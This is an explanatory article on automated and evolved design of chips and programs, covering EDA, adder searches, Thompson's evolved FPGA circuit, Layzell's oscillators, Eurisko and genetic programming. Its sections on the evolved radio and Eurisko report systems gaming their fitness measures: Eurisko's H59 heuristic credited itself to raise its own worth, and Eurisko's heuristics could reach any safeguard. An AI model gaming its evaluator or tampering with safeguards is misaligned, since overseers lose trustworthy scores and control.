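# Evolved and automated design of chips and programs, and whether it could make computing capability grow rapidly

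## How are chips and programs designed, and which parts are automated?

In automated design, a machine proposes candidate solutions and selects among them, while people set the goal and the test. Researchers and companies have used it to produce electronic circuits, computer programs and the physical layouts of chips. It has drawn attention beyond engineering because computers carry out the search, so a faster chip or a more efficient program could speed up the search for its successor. How much this would speed up design overall depends on which parts of the work machines can do and how long the rest takes.

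### From specification to silicon

Architects first decide what a chip has to do and how to design it, including how many processor cores it has, how much memory sits beside them, and how data moves between the two. Engineers turn this specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, often in the language Verilog, which defines what a digital circuit does on each tick of its clock. RTL looks much like a program, except that the parts it describes all work at the same time. Some teams first write C or C++ and use software to translate it into RTL, a step that *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)* (2025) describes as part of modern practice.

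Verification checks whether the RTL does what the specification requires. Engineers simulate the circuit on many inputs and, where they can, prove mathematically that a property holds for every input. The work is slow because a fault may appear only under a rare combination of events. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, found that verification took roughly half of project time. Siemens sells verification software and relied on participants' own reports, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

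After verification comes logic synthesis, which *AutoEDA* (2025) breaks into translating the RTL into an intermediate network of simple logic, making that network smaller and faster, and mapping it onto the manufacturer's ready-made cells. The output is a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. Physical design then turns the netlist into a layout. Floorplanning positions the circuit's large blocks on the chip, placement fixes the position of every gate, another step builds the network that distributes the clock signal, and routing draws the metal wires. Engineers judge the result by power, performance and area (PPA), and check that every signal arrives within its clock tick and that the layout obeys the manufacturer's rules.

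These steps don't always run in order, because a problem in routing can force a change in placement or even in the RTL. In *OpenLayout* (2026), a language model (an AI system trained to produce text) operated the physical-design tools, and a complete run took an average of 53 exchanges with them. Small and medium designs had few or no rule violations, but some of the largest still had violations and missed their timing targets. The specification, the RTL, the netlist and the layout all describe the same machine, and *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) identifies keeping them consistent as the central challenge of chip design.

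At tape-out, the team sends the finished layout to a chip factory, or fab, which takes months to produce the first samples. Engineers then test the samples, and if they find a serious fault, the team must correct the design and pay for another round. Such rounds are common. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects reported success with their first samples, down from 14.4% in 2024.

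Designing a program takes fewer steps than designing a chip. A programmer writes source code, a compiler translates it into instructions that a processor executes, and tests check the result. The programmer can run and time a new version immediately, whereas a chip designer has to rely on simulation until the fab delivers the chip.

### What software took over before modern AI

According to the Computer History Museum's *How Many Engineers Does it Take to Design an IC?*, one or two engineers with slide rules or calculators could design an early chip, and a layout worker then made the masks on plastic sheets. Electronic design automation (EDA) is software that turns a circuit description into a manufacturable layout and checks it. The museum's *1966* traces EDA to IBM in the late 1950s, where engineers used it to document the company's 700 series of computers. By 1966, James Koford's group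 at IBM was capturing circuit modules on graphical displays, checking them for errors and converting them automatically into mask patterns. Koford then moved to Fairchild, where he and his colleagues wrote logic simulators and software for placement and routing. EEJournal describes a system that an engineer named Pistilli built at Bell Labs, which placed and connected about 30 types of standard transistor module for the Safeguard computer.

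Fairchild and Motorola were early sellers of chips that software assembled from a library of standard cells. The original vendors dropped the approach in the early 1970s, largely because computing time was expensive, according to the Computer History Museum's *1967*. VLSI Technology, founded in 1979, and LSI Logic, founded in 1981, later succeeded with it. Cheaper computers presumably helped, which would make this an early, modest case of better chips making more automated chip design affordable.

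Commercial logic synthesis followed in the 1980s. According to the museum, these tools, together with better simulation, placement and routing, let design productivity keep pace with the growing complexity of chips. These earlier gains went into designing more complicated chips, and the large gains promised for newer tools may do the same.

Compilers automated much of the low-level work of programming, much as synthesis did for circuit design. Before compilers, programmers wrote machine instructions directly or in a slightly abbreviated form. A modern compiler chooses the instructions, decides which values to hold in the processor's fastest memory and reorders operations so that the processor spends less time waiting. Computers have helped design computers and write their programs for more than half a century.

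Some of this older software already fits the definition of automated design. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) names simulated annealing, published in 1983, as one of the methods that ended manual layout. An annealing program makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. It also keeps some harmful changes so that the search does not get stuck, but it accepts fewer of them over time. Modern AI extends that kind of search to more steps of the design process. People still define the architecture and make the fundamental decisions about what a chip does, as Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reported in 2026.

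### Candidates, a proposer and an evaluator

Every system of this kind has a space of all the designs the search could reach, a way of proposing candidates from that space, and an evaluator, which is an automatic test that scores each candidate. *EvoX* (2026) formalises recent systems along these lines. A language model generates candidates, an evaluator scores each one, and the system uses the results so far to build its next request to the model, until it reaches a fixed number of evaluations.

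An adder, the circuit that sums two binary numbers, makes a convenient example. Adding column by column produces carries, and the carry out of a column depends on every column to its right. Let x₀ to x₃ stand for what each of four columns does with an incoming carry, and let ∘ be the operation that combines neighbouring columns. The circuit needs the combined result for all four, and the grouping does not affect the answer:

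- x₃ ∘ (x₂ ∘ (x₁ ∘ x₀)), a "ripple" design, in which each operation waits for the one before it;
- (x₃ ∘ x₂) ∘ (x₁ ∘ x₀), a "parallel" design, in which two operations run at once.

The ripple design takes three operations and three steps. The parallel design is faster, with only two steps, but larger, with four operations, because the circuit must also deliver the carries of the lower columns. Adding columns increases the number of possible designs. *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) puts the number for a 32-bit adder at up to 2⁴⁶⁵, or roughly 10¹⁴⁰, which is too many for any computer to try them all, though some of these designs break the rules for a valid adder.

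The evaluator has to combine a circuit's area and delay into one number. *CircuitVAE* (Song, Swope and colleagues, 2024) minimises ω × delay + (1 − ω) × area, where people choose ω, between 0 and 1, to set how much speed matters. Software then synthesises each candidate and measures its delay and area. Methods differ in how they generate the next candidate.

A **genetic algorithm** keeps a population of candidates and repeats four steps. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) lists them as choosing parents, producing offspring by mutation or recombination, scoring the offspring, and selecting the next population. The four-column adder has three places for an optional operation, so three binary digits can describe a design. For example, 000 is the ripple design and 001 is the parallel one. Mutation flips a digit at random, and recombination joins the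 front of one string to the back of another. Neither takes into account whether a change will improve the design, so any direction in the search comes from selection.

Researchers still use the method, now on richer descriptions of circuits. In *CircuitsDNA*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2026) evolved multipliers using six kinds of mutation, including adding a gate, deleting one and reconnecting an input. Each circuit's fitness score was its area plus a large penalty if its errors exceeded a set bound. The multipliers were allowed to give slightly wrong answers, which many neural networks tolerate. In return, the best design's area multiplied by its power was 56% lower than an exact multiplier's on a neural-network workload.

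**Reinforcement learning** trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. In Roy and colleagues' version, each action adds or deletes one operation in the adder, and the reward is the resulting fall in area and delay. A neural network learns from past results to predict how much each possible change will reduce area and delay, including through the later changes it makes possible. Synthesising one 64-bit candidate took up to 36 seconds on average, and a run needed at least 100,000 steps, or about six weeks on a single machine if no candidate recurred. The group spread the work over 192 processes. Its best 64-bit adders took up to 30.2% less area than earlier designs of the same speed, and its best 32-bit adders took up to 16.0% less.

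A **language model** brings knowledge learned from text to the search. In many systems it replaces random mutation, taking the better candidates and writing new ones. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) contrasts the random operators of classical methods with the model's learned associations about meaning, and finds that a model's general capability and its usefulness in such a search are distinct skills. *PrefixAgent* (Zuo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies a language model to the adder problem. The model reasons in writing and requests a specific change, such as regrouping two operations. An external tool makes the change and returns measurements, and the model continues from there. The tools are needed because language models handle graphs of more than about 20 nodes poorly. The paper reports smaller adders than those from earlier methods in nearly all configurations.

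Newer methods of proposing designs don't always find better ones. Song and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm and reinforcement learning on 64-bit adders with the same scoring formula, in which lower is better. The genetic algorithm, the older of the two methods, found the better adder at all three settings of ω, for instance scoring 4.44 against 4.63 at the middle setting. Their own method, which learns a continuous map of the design space and searches along its slopes, beat both. The comparison covers only one task and comes from researchers promoting their own method.

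The evaluator probably matters at least as much as the proposer. Roy and colleagues also optimised adders using a simple formula instead of full synthesis. The resulting circuits beat earlier ones on the formula but became significantly worse after synthesis. A search optimises only what its evaluator measures, and accurate evaluators are often slow. Qi and colleagues had a similar problem with multipliers. Software can often quickly find an input that breaks a bad multiplier, but proving that no such input exists may take far longer.

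### Why speeding up one step helps only so much

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl made an argument about parallel computers that applies to any process with several parts. If a part takes up a share p of the total time, and someone makes that part s times faster, the whole becomes faster by the factor

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If verification takes half of project time (p = 0.5), a tool that made it ten times faster would speed up the whole project by 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times. Reducing verification time to zero would only double the project's speed, as would doing everything except verification instantly. This calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another, though real teams overlap them, and it excludes chip fabrication.

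Amdahl's law also applies within verification, which consists of many tasks. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% called it broadly integrated across the verification flow. AI here includes older machine-learning and optimisation methods. Amdahl's law does not cover improvements in quality, however. If a search finds an adder that no engineer would have found, the chip is better, but the design schedule does not reflect that gain.

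### Three kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In faster-than-exponential growth, that factor rises over time. People often use "exponential" more loosely, to mean any rapid growth.

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (add 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential (multiply by 2) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
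| Faster than exponential (multiply by 2, then 4, then 8 …) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

All three rows are the same at the first step, so a short record of progress isn't enough to tell which kind of growth is happening. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but in the bottom row the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Two claims about automated design go well beyond better adders. The first is that machines could find better chips and programs than human engineers can, or find them much sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good raised a general form of this possibility in 1965. The second is that the gains could compound. Tom's Hardware describes the loop: AI models run on processors that engineers designed with AI's help, and those models can then help design the processors for the next generation of models. The first claim could be true without the second if each improvement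 made the next one harder to find, or if steps outside design limited the speed of progress.

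## What did evolution produce when it designed a circuit on a real chip?

The adder searches scored their candidates in software. A genetic algorithm can also load every candidate onto a physical chip and measure what the chip does. Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) reported the first experiment of this kind on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections a user can rearrange after manufacture. The search produced a working circuit that broke basic rules of digital design, and part of it was still unexplained after months of analysis.

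Thompson's group at the University of Sussex had set out the reasoning a year earlier in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995). Engineers keep complex circuits manageable by dividing them into parts, limiting how the parts affect one another and synchronising everything to a clock. The group argued that people need these rules to analyse what they are designing, but that a search that only measures behaviour can do without them. The main drawback is that the search needs a large number of trials. Simulation may not make the trials faster, because a model detailed enough to capture the physics of the silicon may run as slowly as the real test, or may not be feasible at all. The group had already evolved a controller that kept a real robot away from walls using 32 bits of memory and a few other storage elements.

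### The task and the search

The new circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 volts for the other. The task is trivial with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor for timing, but Thompson allowed neither. The circuit had to measure time using only cells that each respond in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Thompson recalled that many people thought this could not work.

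He used a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with 4,096 cells, and confined the search to a 10 by 10 corner where each cell could connect only to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, set what every cell computed and where its signals went. There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ such strings, or roughly 10⁵⁴².

The genetic algorithm started from 50 random strings. For each new generation, it copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents selected by rank, with the best string producing on average twice as many offspring as the middle one. It recombined parents with a probability of 0.7, cutting the strings at a single point, and then flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

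That mutation rate came partly from theory and partly from trial. Users of genetic algorithms usually begin with a varied population, rely mostly on recombination and stop when the candidates have become alike. Thompson and colleagues expected the candidates to become alike early and then to improve through mutation. With too little mutation, such a population gets stuck, and with too much it loses the gains it has made. For an idealised infinite population without recombination, theoretical biologists had calculated the limit as

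m = ln σ / L,

where m is the chance of mutation per bit, L is the number of bits and σ is the factor by which selection favours the best candidate over the rest. If σ is 2, the limit is ln 2, or about 0.7 mutations per string. Many bits have no effect on the circuit, however, and mutations there do no harm, so the group recommended between one and five. In Thompson's experiment, the population did become nearly uniform before fitness began to rise.

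To score a candidate, the equipment reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second bursts in random order, five at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. Fitness was one tenth of the absolute difference between the 1 kHz total and the 10 kHz total, with each total first multiplied by a calibration constant. Thompson chose the constants so that a circuit that passed its input straight through would score zero. Without them, small measurement effects had given these useless circuits a positive score, and the search had got stuck on them.

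Because the score was based on average voltage, even a slight improvement raised it. Earlier attempts had failed with an evaluator that checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a digital 0 and 1.

Each test used ten half-second bursts and so took five seconds. Testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations therefore took 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. This is consistent with the two to three weeks that Thompson reported for the whole experiment, during which he worked on another project. The search's 250,000 tests covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so it relied on small changes to a string often producing small changes in behaviour.

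### From random wiring to a tone detector

Thompson watched the best circuit of each period on an oscilloscope:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | A copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high part |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz only |
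| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct, apart from rare spikes |
| About 4,100 | Correct, with no visible spikes |

Between generations 1,400 and 2,800, the circuit's outputs for the two tones swapped. This didn't lower the fitness score, because the formula used the absolute difference between the outputs, so either arrangement could score well. Another thousand generations after generation 4,100 produced no visible change.

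Some of the intermediate waveforms would have looked absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output normally goes fully high or fully low. Digital design rules give each gate time to settle into one of those states before the rest of the circuit uses its output. Thompson imposed no such rules, and the search selected circuits that used voltages and timings the rules would have excluded.

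Popular accounts of the experiment add details that are not in Thompson's 1996 paper. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* gives a success rate above 50% at generation 1,400, but Thompson reported no success rate, and guessing between two tones would be right half the time. A 1997 *New Scientist* article, later reposted on a blog (Davidson, 2007), opens with a researcher saying "go" and "stop" into a microphone while the circuit responds. The 1996 paper contains no test with speech, which is a much more complicated signal than two steady tones.

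### Cells with no wired path to the output

Thompson first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output, and this ruled out about half the cells. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant 0 or 1 and measured fitness again. If fitness fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and tried another. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect, so Thompson checked those by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

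Only 32 cells affected the circuit's performance. Some of them had no wired path from their own output to the circuit's output, yet holding them constant made performance worse. Thompson suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. The measured effects were more varied than in some retellings, which say the whole circuit failed without these cells. Holding one of the cells in the top-left corner constant caused only stray pulses or a short delay. Doing the same to a cell at the bottom right caused serious damage, but two working connections also passed through that cell.

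Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell then spent months studying the circuit and described its workings as "bizarre", according to Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware*. They found that the output changed only after the high part of an input cycle had ended, and that it then took just 200 nanoseconds to change. The high part lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz, yet all detectable activity inside the circuit stopped within tens of nanoseconds of the start of the high part. Something in the chip was measuring time while the gates were not switching. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy they built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

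Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give a possible cause as parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of small electric charges in wires and transistors. The unconnected cells were easier to explain. They lay on or beside the paths of signals whose delays were critical, and changing those delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. The analysts could eventually explain how most of the circuit turned a slight difference in its starting state into a steady output, but not exactly how the chip produced that difference.

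The experiment is good evidence that some working circuits would never be found by following human design rules, but weaker evidence that the search did better than engineers could. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon, but he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong, and he did not test a human design under the same restrictions. *Creatures from primordial silicone*, another repost of the *New Scientist* article, says the task appeared impossible for a human designer. That could only be true under Thompson's restrictions, since an engineer could easily have built a tone detector using a clock signal.

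### Dependence on temperature and on the chip

During the search, the chip's case stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C. At that temperature the finished circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below about 1.6 kHz. Both test tones were well outside the range between these thresholds. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Each time, the threshold frequencies moved and the output for one of the two tones became slightly unsteady. The circuit's only time reference was the physical properties of its components, which vary with temperature.

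Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations in the new region, the search had recovered perfect performance. The circuit's dependence on its location was therefore less extreme than the common story suggests, in which it worked on one chip and nowhere else. In 1996 Thompson predicted that the circuit would have trouble on other chips but did not test this. Later tests on a nominally identical chip did find worse performance.

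He proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that tolerated the variation would score well. *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998) describes the follow-up, which used fewer chips. According to Gordon and Bentley, he took the final population from the tone experiment and evolved it further on five FPGAs, which he held at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate. Some robustness emerged in four out of five cases. The result was encouraging, but the trial was small and did not guarantee that a circuit would work everywhere between those limits.

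In a later experiment, reported in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) evolved a circuit under similarly varied conditions, with an optional 6 MHz clock signal. The resulting circuit used the clock, and this time a digital simulation matched the real chip exactly, so the circuit did not rely on hidden physical effects. Its internal signals still contained many brief pulses that an engineer would normally design out. Thompson took this to mean that a search can find designs that are unconventional but still digital, and so might keep some of the novelty without the fragility.

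### The evolved radio

Layzell had meanwhile built his own test equipment. In *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (1998), he complained that commercial FPGAs gave researchers no choice of components and little access for measuring instruments. His board connected plug-in components through a grid of electronic switches that a genetic algorithm could set.

In one experiment, Layzell tried to evolve a circuit from ten transistors that would oscillate steadily at 25 kHz without capacitors. Ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so scoring circuits only on oscillation gave the search no guidance. Layzell therefore also rewarded larger output signals, even if they were noise.

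Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Other circuits scored well through a loophole in the fitness formula, without oscillating steadily. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals stayed stable for the two milliseconds each measurement lasted. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) made the episode famous, and quotes Bird's guess that a single mutation probably made reception possible. It is fair to call the device a radio because it picked up and amplified radio waves, but Bird and Layzell don't describe it tuning to a station or decoding a message.

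Even the real oscillators depended on their specific parts and surroundings. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only with an oscilloscope attached, because current flowed through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading one of them made it work again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the equipment set the switches in their original order.

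Bird and Layzell used the radio to argue that simulation cannot produce a truly new sensor. A programmer has to specify in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit, and someone simulating an oscillator would be unlikely to include emissions from the office computers. The argument is persuasive for effects the programmer left out, but for most engineering, leaving them out is an advantage because customers want an oscillator that works without a particular computer nearby.

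A circuit evolved in simulation may exploit behaviour that real components don't have. Gordon and Bentley describe a compromise by Stoica and colleagues, who tested some candidates in each generation on hardware and others in simulation, to favour circuits that work in both.

### Why the work faded, and an attempt to revive it

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series shortly after Thompson's experiments. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, see this as the reason that research on evolving analogue circuits directly on FPGAs stopped. Xilinx had documented what every configuration bit in the series did, and no setting of the cells could damage the chip, so Thompson could safely load random strings. Manufacturers later kept their configuration formats secret because of cost and security, so researchers could no longer control the cells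 as directly. Others have blamed slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits, but Whitley and colleagues dispute this.

The loss of the chip explains why this kind of experiment stopped, but probably not why evolved circuits stayed small. Gordon and Bentley report that researchers had difficulty evolving even a three-bit multiplier. That work used simulation, so it needed no special chip. Thompson's tone detector occupied a 100-cell corner, had one input and one output, and could be judged from a few seconds of measurement. A processor has far more inputs and internal states than any evaluator could try. The experiment gives no evidence that the same method would work at that scale.

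When a design depends on an individual chip, rapid growth is even harder, because a manufacturer needs one design that works on every copy. This dependence also limits the speed of the search, because a score from one chip may not hold on another. Roy and colleagues could run their adder search in parallel, but Whitley and colleagues could not divide their search among several identical FPGAs.

The method has been more useful when the goal is to adjust a circuit in place for one particular piece of hardware, because the result doesn't need to work elsewhere. Gordon and Bentley describe a system that used evolution to correct manufacturing differences in mobile-phone filters, which allowed cheaper components and raised the share of usable parts. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a proposal to let electronics on space missions reconfigure themselves at temperatures below −220°C or above 470°C.

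Whitley and colleagues restarted the FPGA work after other engineers had decoded the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. Its central column of 96 logic blocks has 82,944 configuration bits, so they restricted which bits the search could change. Loading a candidate took about 3.5 seconds. If each candidate also went through Thompson's five-second test, his 250,000 trials would take nearly 25 days.

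They first evolved circuits with larger output swings, using 50 candidates over 100 generations, and then a pulse oscillator like one of Thompson's early circuits. The oscillator reached its target frequency within 100 generations but drifted from it by as much as 100 Hz. When they loaded it onto three other chips of the same model, two gave no measurable output and the third ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero, and the circuit worked normally again once the chip cooled. These tests confirmed on modern hardware that an evolved circuit can depend heavily on the chip and temperature at which it evolved. In 2021 the group was still trying to reproduce the tone detector, whose experiments each take much longer.

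## Could early search programs match human inventors?

Thompson evolved one small circuit for one task. Two other researchers made a broader claim, that the same program could invent in many fields. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began work on the program Eurisko in 1976 and used it to design fleets for a war game and switches for three-dimensional chips. John Koza, also at Stanford, developed genetic programming from the late 1980s and used it to re-create devices that people had patented. Both men's programs produced designs that rivalled those of experts. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the search rather than to the people who set it up and picked through its results, particularly in Lenat's case.

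### How Eurisko changed its own rules

Lenat's earlier program, AM, explored elementary mathematics. It started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and some 200 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. One heuristic gave an operation on two inputs the same input twice, which turned multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling. In an hour-long run, AM defined 200 new concepts. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982), Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons judged about half of them reasonable, including prime numbers. But the further AM moved from set theory, the less its heuristics helped, and it wasted effort on ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even.

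Lenat tried to solve this by having the program search for new heuristics the same way it searched for mathematical concepts, but at first this failed. In *EURISKO* (1983), he attributed AM's success largely to its programming language, Lisp, because Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short piece of code often produces another meaningful concept. But his heuristics were long blocks of Lisp, and almost any change broke them.

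Eurisko therefore stored each heuristic as a record with dozens of labelled slots. These might hold a quick test of whether the rule applied, an action, and a history of how often the rule had worked and how long it took. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changing one piece now often produced a different rule that still made sense. Heuristics had the same format as everything else in the program, so they could operate on one another. One heuristic was to create specialised versions of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes slow. Because this heuristic fitted its own description, Eurisko specialised it too, producing a narrower rule for things that were usually slow.

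Eurisko gave every record a worth between 0 and 1,000 and adjusted it based on results. One new heuristic, H59, soon reached 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually worked this out, but the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add, so he had to put a small part of the code beyond their reach. Some of Layzell's circuits had exploited their fitness formula in much the same way.

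Lenat also wanted Eurisko to improve the code that controlled its search, but he reports that this always led to bugs. Eurisko made smaller changes too, replacing one equality test with a faster one in parts of its own program. This occasionally helped, but most of the replacements were useless or harmful. Later writers have cited Eurisko in arguments for an intelligence explosion, but these results give those arguments little support.

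### The Traveller fleets

In the Trillion Credit Squadron contest, part of the game *Traveller*, each player designs a fleet of spaceships with a budget of a trillion credits, following about 200 pages of rules. A ship has around 50 parameters with about ten possible values each, which gives about 10⁵⁰ designs for one ship, and a fleet can contain up to 100 ships. Battles need little tactical skill, so the better fleet usually wins.

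Lenat entered 146 records describing the game and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to what most players used. The game's designers had also concluded from a mathematical model that about twenty huge ships were best. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated a battle, compared the winner with the loser and used the differences to propose rules for the next change. Each battle took 2 to 30 minutes, and the search used 1,300 hours of computing in total.

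Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the enemy sank about 15 of them in the first exchange and lost 5 of its own 20. After four exchanges, the enemy had one ship left and Eurisko had 46. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships.

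Some of these designs relied on quirks in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admitted that the program had found loopholes rather than principles of naval design.

One of Eurisko's more general design rules was to set almost every parameter close to, but not at, an extreme value. This rule was still useful when the organisers of a regional tournament announced a dozen rule changes only a couple of days in advance. According to Lenat and colleagues, Eurisko produced a winning fleet in those two days because it could reuse its design rules. This is the best evidence that it had learned more than a single good fleet, although they did not compare it with a search that started from scratch.

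Lenat himself contributed a lot to the win. Every morning he reviewed the night's results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. The 1981 fleet included a tiny lifeboat that no normal enemy could hit, partly because he noticed that it had survived when the rest of its fleet was destroyed. Lenat and colleagues say that Eurisko had not fully detected its importance. However, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, Lenat said he had never played the game by hand.

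The victories show that a search with a simulator, a lot of computing time and a human editor could beat experienced players at a game with fixed rules. It is unclear whether the self-modifying heuristics were responsible, because Lenat reports no trial in which a plain genetic algorithm had the same simulator and number of hours. He did compare random mutation with mutation guided by heuristics in a simulation of evolving animals. Random mutation made almost no progress and guided mutation made rapid progress, but he gives no figures.

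### Switches for three-dimensional chips

James Gibbons, an electrical engineer at Stanford, had found a way to stack layers of working transistors. Few people had experience designing such chips, which Lenat considered an advantage. Eurisko had been less successful in well-explored fields, and after 500 hours on mathematics it had found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory.

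In a first experiment, Eurisko combined regions of silicon and quickly arrived at several standard transistors. Lenat and colleagues gave this result little weight because they had chosen the program's vocabulary with those devices in mind, and each device could be written as a short expression in that vocabulary.

They then switched to a simpler model in which a device is a stack of cube-shaped tiles. Some tiles are metal or insulator, some are silicon treated to conduct by negative charges (n) or positive ones (p), and some are nearly untreated silicon, called channel. A channel tile connects the n tiles on either side of it when metal above or below it is at a high voltage, and connects p tiles when the metal is at a low voltage. Eurisko combined tiles more or less at random for thousands of hours and found almost nothing. It reported a compact memory cell only because it had introduced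 a bug while modifying its own code. The bug connected the design's right edge to its left edge upside down, so the device would have worked only if twisted into a Möbius strip.

In the third experiment, Eurisko could use about a hundred heuristics from its work in other fields. It applied one of these, which made things more symmetrical, to an ordinary transistor, and the researchers judged six of the first twelve results valuable. Gibbons had already invented one of them. The most striking had a channel tile in the middle, n tiles on two opposite sides, p tiles on the other two, and metal above and below. If either piece of metal is high, the n tiles connect, which computes OR. If either is low, the p tiles connect, which computes NAND. A single device therefore does the work of two logic gates, and Gibbons made one in his laboratory in April 1982.

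This was a real invention, and the group called it extremely unintuitive. The published figures conflict on how much the heuristics sped up the search. Guided designs took 30 seconds each, compared with 0.9 seconds for unguided ones. Lenat and colleagues give the unguided success rate as below one in a billion in one place and as one in 10,000 in another. They put the guided rate at one in 10, but Lenat later wrote that about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. The guided search was about three million times as productive per hour on the most favourable figures, and about 40% less productive on the least favourable. The papers may have counted different things as a success, but nobody could check by running the program.

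Lenat kept the code to himself, and when people asked in later decades he said he had no copy. The programmer White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat's papers avoided implementation details. White_Flame found the files in 2023 in a public archive of old Stanford computer accounts, which had kept them behind a password until Lenat's death that year. Another enthusiast has since run Eurisko, almost unchanged, on a modern version of its original Lisp system, so the program was probably not a fiction. But White_Flame reports no attempt to repeat the fleet or circuit results, and a repeat would also need a substitute for Lenat's morning selections.

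Eurisko also needed someone to enter concepts and starting heuristics by hand for every new field. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, this is why Lenat moved on to Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge.

### Growing a circuit from a program

Koza's method, genetic programming, needed much less knowledge of each field. It is a genetic algorithm whose candidates are programs, each represented as a tree. The expression (x × x) + 3 is a tree with the plus sign at the top, 3 on one branch and x × x on the other. Crossover, the main way of making new candidates, cuts a branch from each of two parents and swaps them. If the parents are (x × x) + 3 and 5 × (2 − x), swapping x × x with 2 − x gives (2 − x) + 3 and 5 × (x × x). Both are valid expressions because every branch produces a number, whereas random edits to ordinary program text would usually produce something that does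 not run.

Koza's group designed analog circuits, which work with continuously varying voltages, by evolving programs that build them. Each program starts from the same seed circuit, which has an input, an output and a wire that the program can modify. Some instructions turn a wire into a component, others split a wire in two or connect it to ground, and arithmetic branches set the component values. A standard circuit simulator then calculates how the finished circuit behaves, and the evaluator compares that behavior with the target.

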